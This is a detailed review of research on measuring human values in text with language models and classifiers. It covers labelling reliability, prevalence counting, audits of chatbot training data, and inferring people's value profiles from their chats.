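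Huang and colleagues had a good reason for the stricter rule for users, since inferring what people privately care about is more intrusive than recording what they say. But the rule weakens the finding that Claude's values are concentrated and people's are diverse. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 per cent of conversations, while the most common user value, "authenticity", appeared in 3.8 per cent. Most of the concentration disappears when the model counts only what Claude explicitly stated. "Intellectual honesty", one of the most common values, then appeared in 2.6 per cent. That prompt also excluded ordinary politeness and professionalism, so it may be stricter than the user prompt, but it is still the fairer comparison.

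Comparisons that use the same prompts throughout are safer. Claude and the user shared a value in about 20 per cent of the conversations where Claude supported the user's values, and in 1.2 per cent of those where it strongly resisted them. The uneven rules can't explain that difference, but it is hardly surprising, because "support" here means reinforcing the user's values.

Many of the user labels also don't describe values in Schwartz's sense. "Authenticity" came up most often when people wanted marketing content, fiction or job application materials. They probably wanted the text to sound genuine, which is a preference about a document and may have little to do with their broader goals.

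### How values are spread through a debate

Li and colleagues' debate study uses scores instead of free labels. For each turn, one prompt has the model copy out the premises, the passages that give a reason, an example or a comparison. Its choices agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.71. A second prompt has a model score each premise, together with the claim that the speaker's side is defending, for all ten values. Li and colleagues average the scores over several runs and then convert them into shares. They average the shares first across the premises in each turn, then across turns for each side and the whole debate, so a turn with two premises counts as much as a turn with six.

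They measure how spread out a distribution is by its entropy:

entropy = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over the ten values)

where *p* is a value's share. The entropy is 0 if one value has the whole share and 2.30 if all ten have equal shares. Jerry's reply, with 0.5 for security and 0.25 each for hedonism and conformity, has an entropy of 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.35, or about 1.04. If security had 0.9 and the other two had 0.05 each, it would be 0.39. (Li and colleagues don't say which logarithm they used. This example uses the natural one.)

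They compared human debates in Chinese on 60 topics with debates on the same topics by five systems, including GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Average entropy | Human debates | Machine-written debates |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 1.25 | 1.47–1.55 |
| One side | 1.54 | 1.59–1.76 |
| Whole debate | 1.65 | 1.71–1.76 |

If the logarithms are natural, a typical human turn covers the equivalent of 3.5 equally weighted values, and a typical machine turn 4.3 to 4.7. The gap is smaller over whole debates, and for GPT-5.4 it is no longer statistically significant. A likely reason is that human debaters concentrate on a few values at a time and then move on to others. A team that spends one turn on security and the next on universalism gets the same average as a team that mixes the two in both turns. Consistent with this, successive turns by the same side were less alike in the human debates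 than in the machine debates.

The value annotator had an F1 of 0.82 against human labels. GPT-4o with a direct prompt scored 0.64, BERT 0.25, and a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, 0.20. Li and colleagues don't say what they trained BERT and the SVM on, so the gap to BERT is hard to interpret. BERT may have had unsuitable training data, since it did better on the 2023 arguments even with twice as many categories. The lead over GPT-4o is more informative, though it could come from the annotator's definitions, examples, repeated runs or a better model.

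The annotator's recall was 0.91 and its precision 0.74, so it assigned about 23 per cent more labels than people did. Extra labels tend to raise entropy. This would not affect the comparison if it happened equally in human-written and machine-written debates, but Li and colleagues describe people labelling only human-written ones.

A group of 120 current and former university debaters also rated the debates without knowing who or what had written them. They gave the human debates the highest average for focus on a core of values, 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5.4. When a direct comparison on focus included a human debate, they preferred it 74 per cent of the time. The judges didn't use the annotator's scores, so their ratings are good independent support. The support isn't conclusive, because the judges also rated the human debates as much more human-like and so could probably often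 guess the source.

### Combining language models with trained classifiers

A language model can also produce training data for a smaller classifier. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) collected 5,000 chatbot replies to 2,500 questions designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 labelled each reply as supporting (+1), opposing (−1) or unrelated to (0) each of 58 specific values. Because its answers changed with the wording, the study used five prompts. One prompt presented all the values together, one split them into two sets, and one went through them in sequence. The other two changed the order of the values and told GPT-4 to act as an expert in sociology and psychology. The majority answer became the label, and three people with master's degrees in psychology corrected the labels for the replies on which GPT-4's answers varied most across prompts.

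One of the questions was how much hitmen cost. A reply that warned about the law got +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. A reply that listed prices got −1 for conformity and security but +1 for achievement, apparently because it completed the task. This is an odd use of the label, since Schwartz defines achievement as personal success by social standards. Yao and colleagues report that the replies served achievement even more than social values such as security, but this may show only that chatbots usually answer the question.

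They then trained several classifiers on these labels. The best, based on Llama-2-7B, had an accuracy of 83.2 per cent, with 94 per cent for stimulation and 63 per cent for benevolence. Few replies involved stimulation, so "no connection" was usually the right answer for that value. Since GPT-4 had produced most of the labels, the accuracy mainly measures how well the classifier imitates GPT-4.

In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) label values with a fine-tuned model before turning to GPT-4o. They trained Llama-2-13B on the short arguments from Touché23-ValueEval, adding explanations of the labels written by GPT-4o-mini and about 8,000 generated examples, many of them for rare values. This model labels each argument five times. The system accepts values the model picks every time and rejects those it never picks. GPT-4o decides the rest, about three of the twenty categories per argument,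 and needs definitions for only those categories.

| Method | F1 on arguments | Words or parts of words sent to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.41 | none |
| GPT-4o, all values in one prompt | 0.52 | 2,400 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-2-13B alone | 0.57 | none |
| GPT-4o, one value at a time, with reasoning | 0.58 | 3,600 |
| Llama-2-13B, then GPT-4o | 0.69 | 450 |

The combined system clearly beat the winner of the 2023 competition, which scored 0.56 using only trained classifiers. GPT-4o without fine-tuning roughly matched that winner. On ValueNet's one-sentence situations, GPT-4o-mini, prompted about one value at a time, had a test accuracy of 0.78, the same as the combined system and far above BERT. Neither dataset contains conversations, but the results show that language models can label values without training data, although the data still improved results a lot on arguments.

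### Changing the prompt or the model

Small changes to a prompt can change the labels. When Zhu and colleagues gave a model all the definitions at once, it tended to choose values near the beginning and end of the list. When they asked about each value separately, it labelled the value "relevant" more than 60 per cent of the time, which fell to 40 per cent if it reasoned first.

A bias towards "relevant" is plausible, but those percentages don't fit the other results and may come from a different set of questions. Only about 15 per cent of the correct answers are "relevant", so a model that answered "relevant" 60 per cent of the time would be wrong on at least 45 per cent of the questions, whereas Zhu and colleagues report accuracies of 85 per cent or more for the same method.

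Yao and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt more directly. When they repeated the same prompt, GPT-4 gave consistent labels more than 80 per cent of the time. When they varied the prompt, consistency fell to about 0.65 for the 58 specific values and 0.72 for the ten broad ones. They point out that their human annotators were no more consistent with one another. That is a fair defence of GPT-4, but a researcher who tries only one prompt still can't know how much of the result depends on its wording.

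Ratings also depend on the model. Koo and colleagues had twelve models rate 245 conversations for ten values. Pairs of models differed by an average of 0.84 points on the five-point scale, which they describe as typically agreeing within one point. Two raters who picked 3, 4 or 5 at random would differ by an average of 0.89 points, so the 0.84 figure is hard to judge without knowing which scores the models used.

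The figure also leaves out many disagreements. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so 245 conversations and ten values allow 161,700 comparisons, but Koo and colleagues report only 53,389. In most of the others, at least one model had presumably answered "no data". If one model found strong evidence of benevolence and another found none, the average would not include that disagreement. The models agreed more on a person's overall ranking of values, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but this does not show whether a profile inferred from chats describes the person.

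Models' agreement with people depends heavily on the texts. For posts on X, GPT-4o without extra training agreed with raters slightly less than two raters agreed with each other. For the Russian texts of Chetvergov and colleagues, at least one of each text's two human annotators supported the models' label in 88 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the value. But these texts were probably easier than average, because two language models had already agreed on them.

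### Models labelling text by other models

In *Values in the Wild*, Claude labelled its own replies. Huang and colleagues accept that its training may make it more likely to find helpfulness, but add that it may also recognise the principles behind its replies better than another model would. A simple test would be to have models from several companies label the same replies, which could be done with WildChat without exposing private conversations.

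*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) includes a similar test on morals that people and language models wrote for stories. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled 588 morals written by people and 392 written by GPT-4o and Gemini. Both found Schwartz's values more often in the machine-written morals. If each model had favoured its own writing, they should have disagreed about which model's morals contained more values, but the published comparison combines the two groups. The result also can't rule out a preference for machine-written text in general. *Lessons Without Borders?* suggests that models state common values more explicitly than people do, which seems likely. Human labels for a sample of the morals would help to test this explanation.

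### People reviewing a model's labels

Many teams have people review the model's labels as a safeguard. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this practice with 410 crowdworkers, who labelled excerpts from community conversations, mainly about vaccination in New York. The labels were themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" rather than values, but they required similar interpretation. Some workers saw suggestions from a language model, and others labelled without them. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

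The workers' labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40 per cent without suggestions and by 81 to 87 per cent with them, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted labels, but 0.79 when the same answers were measured against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. The number of excerpts labelled with one rare theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The workers felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work faster, perhaps partly because they also had to rate them.

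The suggestions may sometimes have been right. A worker might overlook a theme and then recognise it in GPT-4's suggestion, and the experiment can't distinguish this from deference. Experts may also be harder to sway than crowdworkers. But the result weakens one argument for Value FULCRA's labels. Yao and colleagues found that their annotators agreed much more when they revised GPT-4's labels than when they started from scratch, and took this as evidence that the labels were valid. However, people who all see the same suggestion tend to agree whether or not it is right.

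A stricter check hides the model's answer among other options. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used Huang and colleagues' prompt with a small open Mistral model on chatbot replies from preference data, then took 100 replies for each of fifteen values. Three annotators per reply saw the model's value mixed with three others and could choose any number of the four, or none.

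At least one of the three annotators chose the model's value for 77 per cent of the replies on average, which is a lenient standard. The figure was 99 per cent for violence and 97 for deception, but 54 for curiosity and 38 for empathy. For 46 per cent of the replies, all three annotators had no chosen value in common. The weaker model may explain some of the difference from the 98.8 per cent in *Values in the Wild*, but the stricter check probably contributes too.

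People were less likely to confirm the model's labels for empathy than for any of the other fourteen values, although empathy was the most common label. Arora and colleagues think this is because people expect every chatbot to sound empathetic and notice empathy only when a reply goes further than usual. Huang and colleagues' reviewers had the same difficulty with helpfulness and professionalism.

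## Counting values across many texts

People who run a value classifier over thousands of texts often want to know only how common a value is (its prevalence), or whether it is more common in one group of texts than in another. A classifier that is better at labelling individual texts can be worse at estimating prevalence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences appeal to security. One classifier finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 40 others, so it counts 100. A second finds 80 and wrongly flags 60 others, so it counts 140. The second classifier has the higher F1 (0.67 against 0.60) but overstates the prevalence of security by 40 per cent.

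In their measurement study, Yeste and Rosso tested how accurately value classifiers count values. They compared the classifiers' totals with the experts' on 14,569 ValuesML sentences kept out of training, which came from 466 news articles and 56 party manifestos.

### The threshold decides the total

Yeste and Rosso's best ensemble gave very different totals at different thresholds, although its probabilities stayed the same. In the table, a mention is one value in one sentence.

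| Threshold | Macro-F1 | Mentions counted, compared with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| The default, 0.5 | 0.284 | 39% too few |
| One threshold, tuned for macro-F1 | 0.335 | 28% too many |
| One per value, each tuned for F1 | 0.338 | 30% too many |
| One per value, matched to prevalence | 0.336 | Within 1% |

Thresholds tuned for F1 overcount because F1 rewards generous labelling of rare values. Yeste and Rosso instead set each threshold so that the classifier assigned a label as often as the annotators had in the validation data. If the annotators had found a value in 3 per cent of sentences, the classifier would also label 3 per cent. The classifier still makes mistakes, but it misses as many sentences as it wrongly flags, so the errors cancel in the total. The threshold then stays fixed, so a new collection with more of the value still gets a higher count. Even 50 annotated documents were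 typically enough to get within about 4 per cent of the total.

The match within 1 per cent partly reflects how closely the test sentences resembled the validation sentences. Simply assuming that each value was as common as in the validation data would have given an error of 0.27 percentage points per value, compared with 0.21 for the classifier. A classifier is more useful for texts that differ from the annotated sample, but the counts were less accurate for such texts. For a single language, the total was off by 16.5 per cent on average and by up to 45 per cent.

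Labels from a language model gave much worse counts. Yeste and Rosso gave Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, some labelled examples in its prompt. It overcounted mentions of values by 86 per cent, or by 61 per cent when a filter first removed sentences that seemed to express no value. After fine-tuning on the training labels, it undercounted them by 54 per cent. With the filter, it reversed the difference in stimulation between manifestos and news. The experts found stimulation in 6.9 per cent of manifesto sentences and 2.1 per cent of news sentences, while Gemma found it in 1.7 and 4.9 per cent.

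These figures provide little evidence of how a leading model would do, because Gemma-2-9B is far weaker than the best models of 2026 and each result comes from a single run. But overcounting isn't unique to small models, since Li and colleagues' debate annotator also assigned more labels than people did.

### Why differences between groups shrink

Comparing groups seems safer than estimating totals, since a classifier that overcounts everywhere might still get the differences right. Usually it doesn't. Let *p* be the share of texts that really express a value. The true positive rate (*tpr*, the same as recall) is the share of those texts that the classifier finds, and the false positive rate (*fpr*) is the share of the other texts that it wrongly flags. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021), which compares ways of estimating prevalence, gives the counted share as

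counted share = *p* × *tpr* + (1 − *p*) × *fpr*

If another group has a true share of *q* and the classifier makes errors at the same rates there, subtracting one counted share from the other gives

counted difference = (*p* − *q*) × *tpr* − (*p* − *q*) × *fpr* = (*p* − *q*) × (*tpr* − *fpr*)

The false positives reduce the difference because they occur only in texts without the value, and the group where the value is more common has fewer such texts. Unless the classifier is perfect, *tpr* − *fpr* is less than 1, so the counted difference is smaller than the true difference.

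In Yeste and Rosso's example, a value appears in 14 per cent of manifesto sentences and 6 per cent of news sentences. The classifier finds half of the sentences that express it and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Manifestos | News | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 14% | 6% | 8 |
| Labelled correctly | 7% | 3% | 4 |
| Labelled wrongly | 4.3% | 4.7% | −0.4 |
| Counted share | 11.3% | 7.7% | 3.6 |

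The formula gives the same answer, 8 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 3.6. The average of the two counted shares is 9.5 per cent, close to the true average of 10 per cent, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

Differences between the nine original languages of ValuesML shrank in this way, to an average of 58 per cent of their true size with prevalence-matched thresholds. Differences between manifestos and news kept 96 per cent of their size because the classifier's error rates differed between the two kinds of text. Where manifestos expressed a value more often than news, the classifier also tended to flag it wrongly more often in manifestos. It wrongly flagged concern for all people in 8.1 per cent of the manifesto sentences that lacked it, but in only 2.8 per cent of such news sentences. These extra false positives widened the differences by about as much as the formula would have shrunk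 them. Yeste and Rosso warn that the two errors may not cancel in another collection.

### Correcting each group with its own annotated texts

One way to undo the shrinkage is to solve the formula for the true share:

*p* = (counted share − *fpr*) / (*tpr* − *fpr*)

For the manifestos in the example, the adjusted count is (11.3 − 5) / 45 = 0.14, which is correct. But this method is reliable only if the error rates are the same in every group, and in the real data they weren't. There, the adjustment enlarged differences that were already about the right size. Manifestos expressed concern for all people 10.2 points more often than news, but the adjusted counts gave a difference of 30.4 points.

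A better method, prediction-powered inference, uses annotated texts from each group. Researchers run the classifier on those texts, subtract its estimate from the annotators' and add the difference to the classifier's estimate for the rest of the group. Suppose the classifier's estimate for the annotated manifestos is 10 per cent and the annotators' is 12.5 per cent. The researchers would add 2.5 percentage points to the classifier's estimate of 11.3 per cent for the other manifestos, giving 13.8 per cent. They would calculate a separate correction for news, so they would not have to assume anything about it when correcting the manifesto estimate.

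Yeste and Rosso first recalibrated the classifier's probabilities so that, for example, about 30 per cent of sentences given a probability of 0.3 have the value. They then averaged the probabilities and applied this correction to the averages. The expert labels contained 126 statistically clear differences between languages. Yeste and Rosso detected 86 per cent of them with the corrected estimates, compared with 49 per cent using prevalence-matched counts and 74 per cent using only the annotated documents. The average error in a language's total fell from 16.5 to about 4 per cent.

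That result required about 58 annotated documents per language. With 22 per language, the method found 60 per cent of the clear differences, compared with 51 per cent for counting, and with six it did worse than counting. Researchers with so few documents could instead measure the average shrinkage on annotated data and divide the measured differences by it, as in 3.6 / 0.45 = 8. This brought language differences to 90 per cent of their true size on average, but it also magnified the noise in small differences, which increased the typical error.

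The correction may partly reflect the annotators' habits. A separate team labelled each language, and the Hebrew team found values far more often than the French and English teams. A correction learned from the Hebrew annotations reproduces that team's tendency to label more values, along with any differences in the Hebrew texts themselves.

### The audit of three chatbot datasets

In *Value Imprint*, Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on annotated texts from Anthropic's preference data. They then ran it on three datasets: all of that preference data, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, and Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4. They had no annotated texts from WebGPT or Alpaca GPT-4. The table shows three of the seven value categories.

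| Dataset | Texts | Wisdom/knowledge | Information seeking | Justice/rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, labelled by hand | 6,501 | 30.75% | 36.96% | 3.12% |
| Anthropic, preferred | 169,352 | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% |
| Anthropic, rejected | 169,352 | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% |
| Alpaca GPT-4 | 52,002 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% |
| WebGPT | 19,578 | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% |

Obi and colleagues report that wisdom was the most common value in all three datasets, but in their own hand labels for Anthropic's data, information seeking leads wisdom by six points. In the classifier's count, wisdom leads by two points, and justice has little more than half of its hand-labelled share. They drew the 6,501 hand-labelled exchanges at random, so apart from annotators' mistakes, the hand-labelled shares should be within about 1.2 points of the truth for information seeking and wisdom, and 0.4 points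 for justice. The hand-labelled sample is probably the better estimate, and running the classifier on another 300,000 texts added errors without adding much precision.

WebGPT and Alpaca have no hand labels to compare with, but the result for WebGPT is at least plausible. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that 98 per cent of the roughly 21,500 comparisons they collected used questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations of things such as why society decided that certain words were "bad". People mostly want deeper understanding from that forum, which the scheme counts as wisdom. The 78 per cent therefore mainly reflects where OpenAI found its questions. It can't show which values the raters preferred, because Obi and colleagues used only the first of the two answers to each question, whether or not raters had chosen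 it.

The formula for adjusted counts shows that the figure of 78 per cent for wisdom in WebGPT is uncertain. If the classifier's precision and recall for wisdom were both about 0.82, in line with its F1 on Anthropic's data, it would wrongly flag about 8 per cent of the exchanges without wisdom. If its error rates were the same on WebGPT, the true share of wisdom there would be about 95 per cent. But WebGPT's answers are long and cite web pages, so there is little reason to expect the same error rates. Labelling a few hundred texts from each dataset by hand would have allowed a proper correction.

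### Why preferred and rejected replies look the same

The shares for preferred and rejected texts in Anthropic's data differ by only 0.13 points for wisdom and 0.11 for information seeking, and they are identical for justice. If the labels captured what raters liked about replies, at least one category should be noticeably more common in the preferred texts. Ordinary shrinkage is too small to hide such a difference. With the error rates above, *tpr* − *fpr* is about 0.73, so a counted difference of 0.13 points implies a true difference of about 0.2.

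A more likely explanation is that the labels mostly follow the user's request, which is the same in both texts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data. A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two replies and picked the more helpful one, or the more harmful one when the task was to provoke bad behaviour. The two texts in a pair therefore differ only in the last reply.

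*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) includes a pair of replies to a user who says that getting drunk feels good. The preferred reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead. The rejected one says "I'm glad that you're enjoying your alcohol intake" and asks how the user feels when sober. The replies differ a lot in quality, but a careful annotator could easily give both exchanges the same label because both are about the user's well-being. Even a perfect classifier would then give them the same label.

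The classifier's limit of 128 tokens made a difference even harder to find. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chatbot models, gives average lengths for Anthropic's data. In the helpfulness part, a text has 251.5 tokens and its last reply has 88.4, so the reply would start after about 163 tokens, beyond the limit. In the part about harmful requests, the last reply would start after about 106 tokens and have 46.4, so the classifier would get roughly the first half of it. Many conversations are shorter or longer than average, and the two models split words slightly differently. Still, the limit probably often removed the only part in which the two texts differed.

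The replies differ in ways that a program can partly detect. Oprea and Bâra tested ten models that used only the text, and the models picked the preferred reply in 60 to 72 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The preferences are also noisy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. Even a better classifier might therefore find only a small difference in values.

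The labels within a pair can differ even when the totals are equal. The preferred reply might change the label from information seeking to empathy in one pair and do the reverse in another, leaving the totals equal. Obi and colleagues could check this by counting the pairs whose labels differ. They could also run the classifier on the requests alone. If the labels hardly changed, the replies would have contributed little to the audit.

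### Are prosocial values underrepresented?

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets favour "information-utility values" and underrepresent prosocial and civic ones, including well-being and justice. They worry that a model trained on such data will do badly in situations that call for empathy or democratic reasoning, especially in medicine or law enforcement. They are concerned about variety as well as quantity, because a handful of examples can't cover the many forms a question of justice might take.

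There is a good case that the broad pattern is real. People checked 500 of the classifier's labels and judged 84 per cent correct. If that rate held in each dataset, wisdom would still lead in both WebGPT and Alpaca even in the worst case, where every error labelled information seeking as wisdom. In Alpaca, wisdom would then fall to about 51 per cent and information seeking would rise to about 42. Classifier error is also unlikely to explain why justice is so rare. Its true share in WebGPT could reach 2 per cent only if the classifier missed 98 per cent of the cases. The hand labels in Anthropic's data, which involved no classifier, show the same pattern.

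The check is less informative about the rare categories. If the 500 labels were a random selection from all three datasets, only about seven would have been justice labels. Obi and colleagues advise against treating the results as "absolutes instead of pointers", which seems right.

Their concern could still be valid even though the labels follow the request. A model learns from the situations in its training data, so if hardly anyone asks about rights, it gets little practice at answering such questions. On this reading, the audit measures which subjects and needs come up, so it's useful for finding gaps.

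The count is weaker evidence about the values that training rewards. Allowing only one label per exchange also makes prosocial values look rarer than they are. Obi and colleagues call values such as justice "underrepresented" but don't say how common they ought to be. By their hand labels, the five categories other than wisdom and information seeking make up 32 per cent of Anthropic's data, which is not obviously too little. Their concern is more convincing for Alpaca, where the classifier assigns only 7 per cent of the data to the same five categories.

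## From expressed values to a speaker's value profile

Researchers can also count how often each value appears in one person's messages. These counts produce a value profile, which summarises the speaker with one score per value dimension. If 30 of Jerry's last 100 messages appealed to security and 2 to achievement, his profile would score security far above achievement. Accurate labels are enough to make the profile a correct description of his messages.

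A profile of the values Jerry expresses describes Jerry himself only if further conditions hold. He must tend to bring up what he cares about, not just what will please the robot. The choice of topics must not determine the result, as it would if the robot only ever wrote to him about the gym. The method must also handle silence sensibly, because Jerry may care deeply about his religion and never mention it to the robot.

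### Keeping a chatbot in character

Qiu and colleagues used value scores to make a chatbot talk more like its assigned character. They worked with Persona-Chat, a dataset of conversations in which each speaker has a persona of at least five sentences, such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children". Their value model gives ten scores to each persona sentence and each utterance the chatbot generates. During training, the chatbot receives a reward when its utterances match the persona.

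To compare an utterance with a persona sentence, the method multiplies their scores value by value and adds up the products. The total, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, is high if both serve the same values and negative if one serves what the other harms. The method pairs each utterance with the persona sentence that gives the highest total, *r*. If *r* is positive, the utterance earns

reward = *r*^(1 + *n*)

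where *n* is the number of utterances in the dialogue that share this persona sentence. Two utterances with an *r* of 0.8 earn 0.64 each if they match different sentences, but only 0.51 each if they match the same one. This discourages the chatbot from bringing up skiing in every turn.

When the total is negative, the published formula penalizes weaker conflicts more heavily. An utterance with an *r* of −0.1 would lose 100 points, while one with an *r* of −0.9 would lose only 1.2. This may be a misprint, since penalties of that size would far outweigh the rewards.

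The table shows the hit rate, which is how often a model ranked the real next reply first among several candidates. The revised personas rephrase the original sentences or make them more general or more specific.

| Model | Original personas | Revised personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.51% | 10.31% |
| GPT-2 with the value reward | 16.44% | 12.19% |
| DialoGPT | 20.20% | 15.80% |
| DialoGPT with the value reward | 20.97% | 18.83% |

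The gains are too consistent across five training runs to be luck. DialoGPT improved most on the revised personas, where matching words should help less, which suggests that the value scores capture more than shared vocabulary. But GPT-2 gained about 1.9 points on both kinds of persona. The experiment also didn't compare this reward with one for general similarity in meaning, so the improvement may have little to do with values.

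Profiling speakers in Persona-Chat is easier because someone wrote their personas in advance. Qiu and colleagues also try the harder task of inferring a speaker's values from a single sentence. From "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed", they conclude that the speaker values power and conformity, and from "I miss mom", that the speaker values benevolence. Neither sentence is enough evidence for its conclusion, since the parent may be following a doctor's advice and selfish people can also miss their mothers. ValueNet's workers judged how situations relate to a value, not what sort of person would describe them.

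### Encouraging people to voice their values

In *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to strengthen the values of people in distress. Some modern therapies do this by helping people commit to goals that matter to them.

Kim and colleagues first analysed existing support conversations between crowdworkers. Among people who began with the strongest negative emotions, those who improved most expressed an average of 7.9 positive values in their last four turns, compared with 6.5 for the others. This is weak evidence that voicing values helps, since people who already feel better may talk more about good things.

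The system has three parts, two of them trained on r/offmychest, a Reddit forum where people share personal troubles. A detector predicts three values to encourage at each turn, and a generator drafts a reply meant to bring them out. A third model decides whether to use the draft and writes the actual reply. During training, this model was rewarded each time a target value appeared in the user's next three turns. To label the Reddit comments, Kim and colleagues used a classifier trained on short arguments, which had won the 2023 ValueEval competition.

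They tested the system on users simulated by GPT-4o-mini. By the system's own measure, it brought out the target values in the next turn 72 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-4o-mini with the same target values and drafts. However, a version that encouraged positive emotions rather than values did about as well when a language model judged which chatbot had strengthened users' values more. Two co-authors who were clinical psychologists liked how the system acknowledged people's difficulties and pointed out their strengths, but wanted it to understand each person's circumstances better and to ask what a value meant to them.

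That last suggestion matters for profiling because the detector picks values that other people expressed in similar conversations, which the user may not hold. A chatbot like this also makes a user's words harder to interpret. If it keeps steering Jerry towards his family, his next appeal to benevolence is partly a result of that steering.

### Different profiles for different relationships

*Value Faces*, the system for private chats, makes a separate profile for each of a person's relationships. Koo and colleagues have a language model rate each of the ten values from 1 to 5 in every conversation, or answer "no data".

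The model also estimates, from 0 to 100, how informative each conversation is about values and how confident it is in each rating. These determine how much a rating counts:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × informativeness / 100) × confidence / 100

Suppose Jerry gets a 5 for benevolence in a long talk with his sister (informativeness 100, confidence 90) and a 2 in a brief exchange about parking (informativeness 25, confidence 50). The weights are 0.9 and 0.2, so his weighted average is 4.5, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5. This is reasonable if the model gives lower confidence scores when it is guessing, but a confident misreading will count heavily.

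Koo and colleagues tested the system on 79 chat logs from 18 people, mostly students. They built profiles from 70 per cent of the conversations and used them to guess which relationship each remaining conversation came from. The guesses were right 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance. So a person's expressed values differ between relationships but overlap a lot.

Before seeing their profiles, participants also answered questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards one contact than another. Leaving out neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The questions covered the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement on a typical difference would probably be lower. The questions were about how people come across, so they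 tested expressed values.

In interviews, participants gave examples of how topics and roles can shape a profile. One scored high on achievement in a group about speedrunning, which means finishing video games as fast as possible, and explained that this was what the group talked about. A second participant had led one student project and been an ordinary member of another. His profile showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, though his values may not have changed between the two.

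Other participants pointed out what was missing from the chats. One said he valued achievement "way more than I expressed in conversations". Others had their important conversations by phone or in person. Another participant got a low rating for universalism because the model interpreted a joke literally.

Koo and colleagues accept all this, since their profiles describe only expressed values. Their work doesn't settle how much chats can reveal about the values a person holds.

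### A month of chats compared with a questionnaire

Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested this more directly in *AI and My Values*. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with Day, a chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4, for an average of about three and a half weeks. Day's instructions were to act like a good friend and ask about new topics, and they did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages about things like work, food, games and burnout.

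Participants also completed Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which has three items for each of the nineteen values. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be wealthy, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. A language model then answered the same 57 items on each participant's behalf, based on their chats.

The model gave the same rating as the participant for 30.1 per cent of items and was within one point for 63.6 per cent. Two people picking ratings at random would be within one point 44 per cent of the time, so the second figure is only about 20 percentage points above chance. At the level of whole values, the rank correlation was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

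Part of that correlation may reflect priorities that most people share. Most people rate caring for those close to them above having power over others, so a model could do fairly well by predicting the same typical profile for everyone. The results for single values are more informative. The kappa in this table is weighted, so large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Value | Same rating | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
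|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence: caring | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Power: resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security: societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction: thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For self-direction of thought, three quarters of the ratings were within one point, but the kappa was almost zero. This is probably because nearly everyone rated it highly and so did the model, without distinguishing who rated it higher than others. The average kappa over all nineteen values was only 0.25. Humility had the highest kappa, although classifiers detect it very poorly in arguments and news. With only 20 people, though, the ranking of the values could easily change in another sample.

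Some of the errors occurred because participants had never discussed the value being rated. For example, one participant rated the security of society 5, but the model gave it a 2. The questionnaire format required the model to answer every item, with no equivalent of the "no data" option in *Value Faces*. In other cases the model relied on trivial evidence. One participant rated wealth 5, but the model gave it a low rating for him, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab.

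The model sometimes made reasonable inferences about subjects that never came up. It correctly gave another participant a 5 for the security of society, based on his interest in law school, strategy games and the risks of AI. A conversation can contain evidence about a topic it never mentions, but a profile should show which scores are guesses of this kind.

When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one from their own questionnaire. Some of the other five had good reasons for their choice. One had misread several of the questions, and another thought that Korean respondents like her tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale. The questionnaire is also an imperfect measure of held values, so some disagreements between the charts may come from errors in the questionnaire.

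Thirteen participants finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. This is poor evidence of accuracy, because the model's explanations could persuade people to accept its answers. The participant with the low rating for societal security read the explanation that he doesn't think about the subject, then said, "this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself or been persuaded by a fluent argument. Yun and colleagues think such explanations should include reasons for doubt and the messages they rely on. Answers that people gave before seeing the model's output are a much more useful check on accuracy than their approval afterwards.

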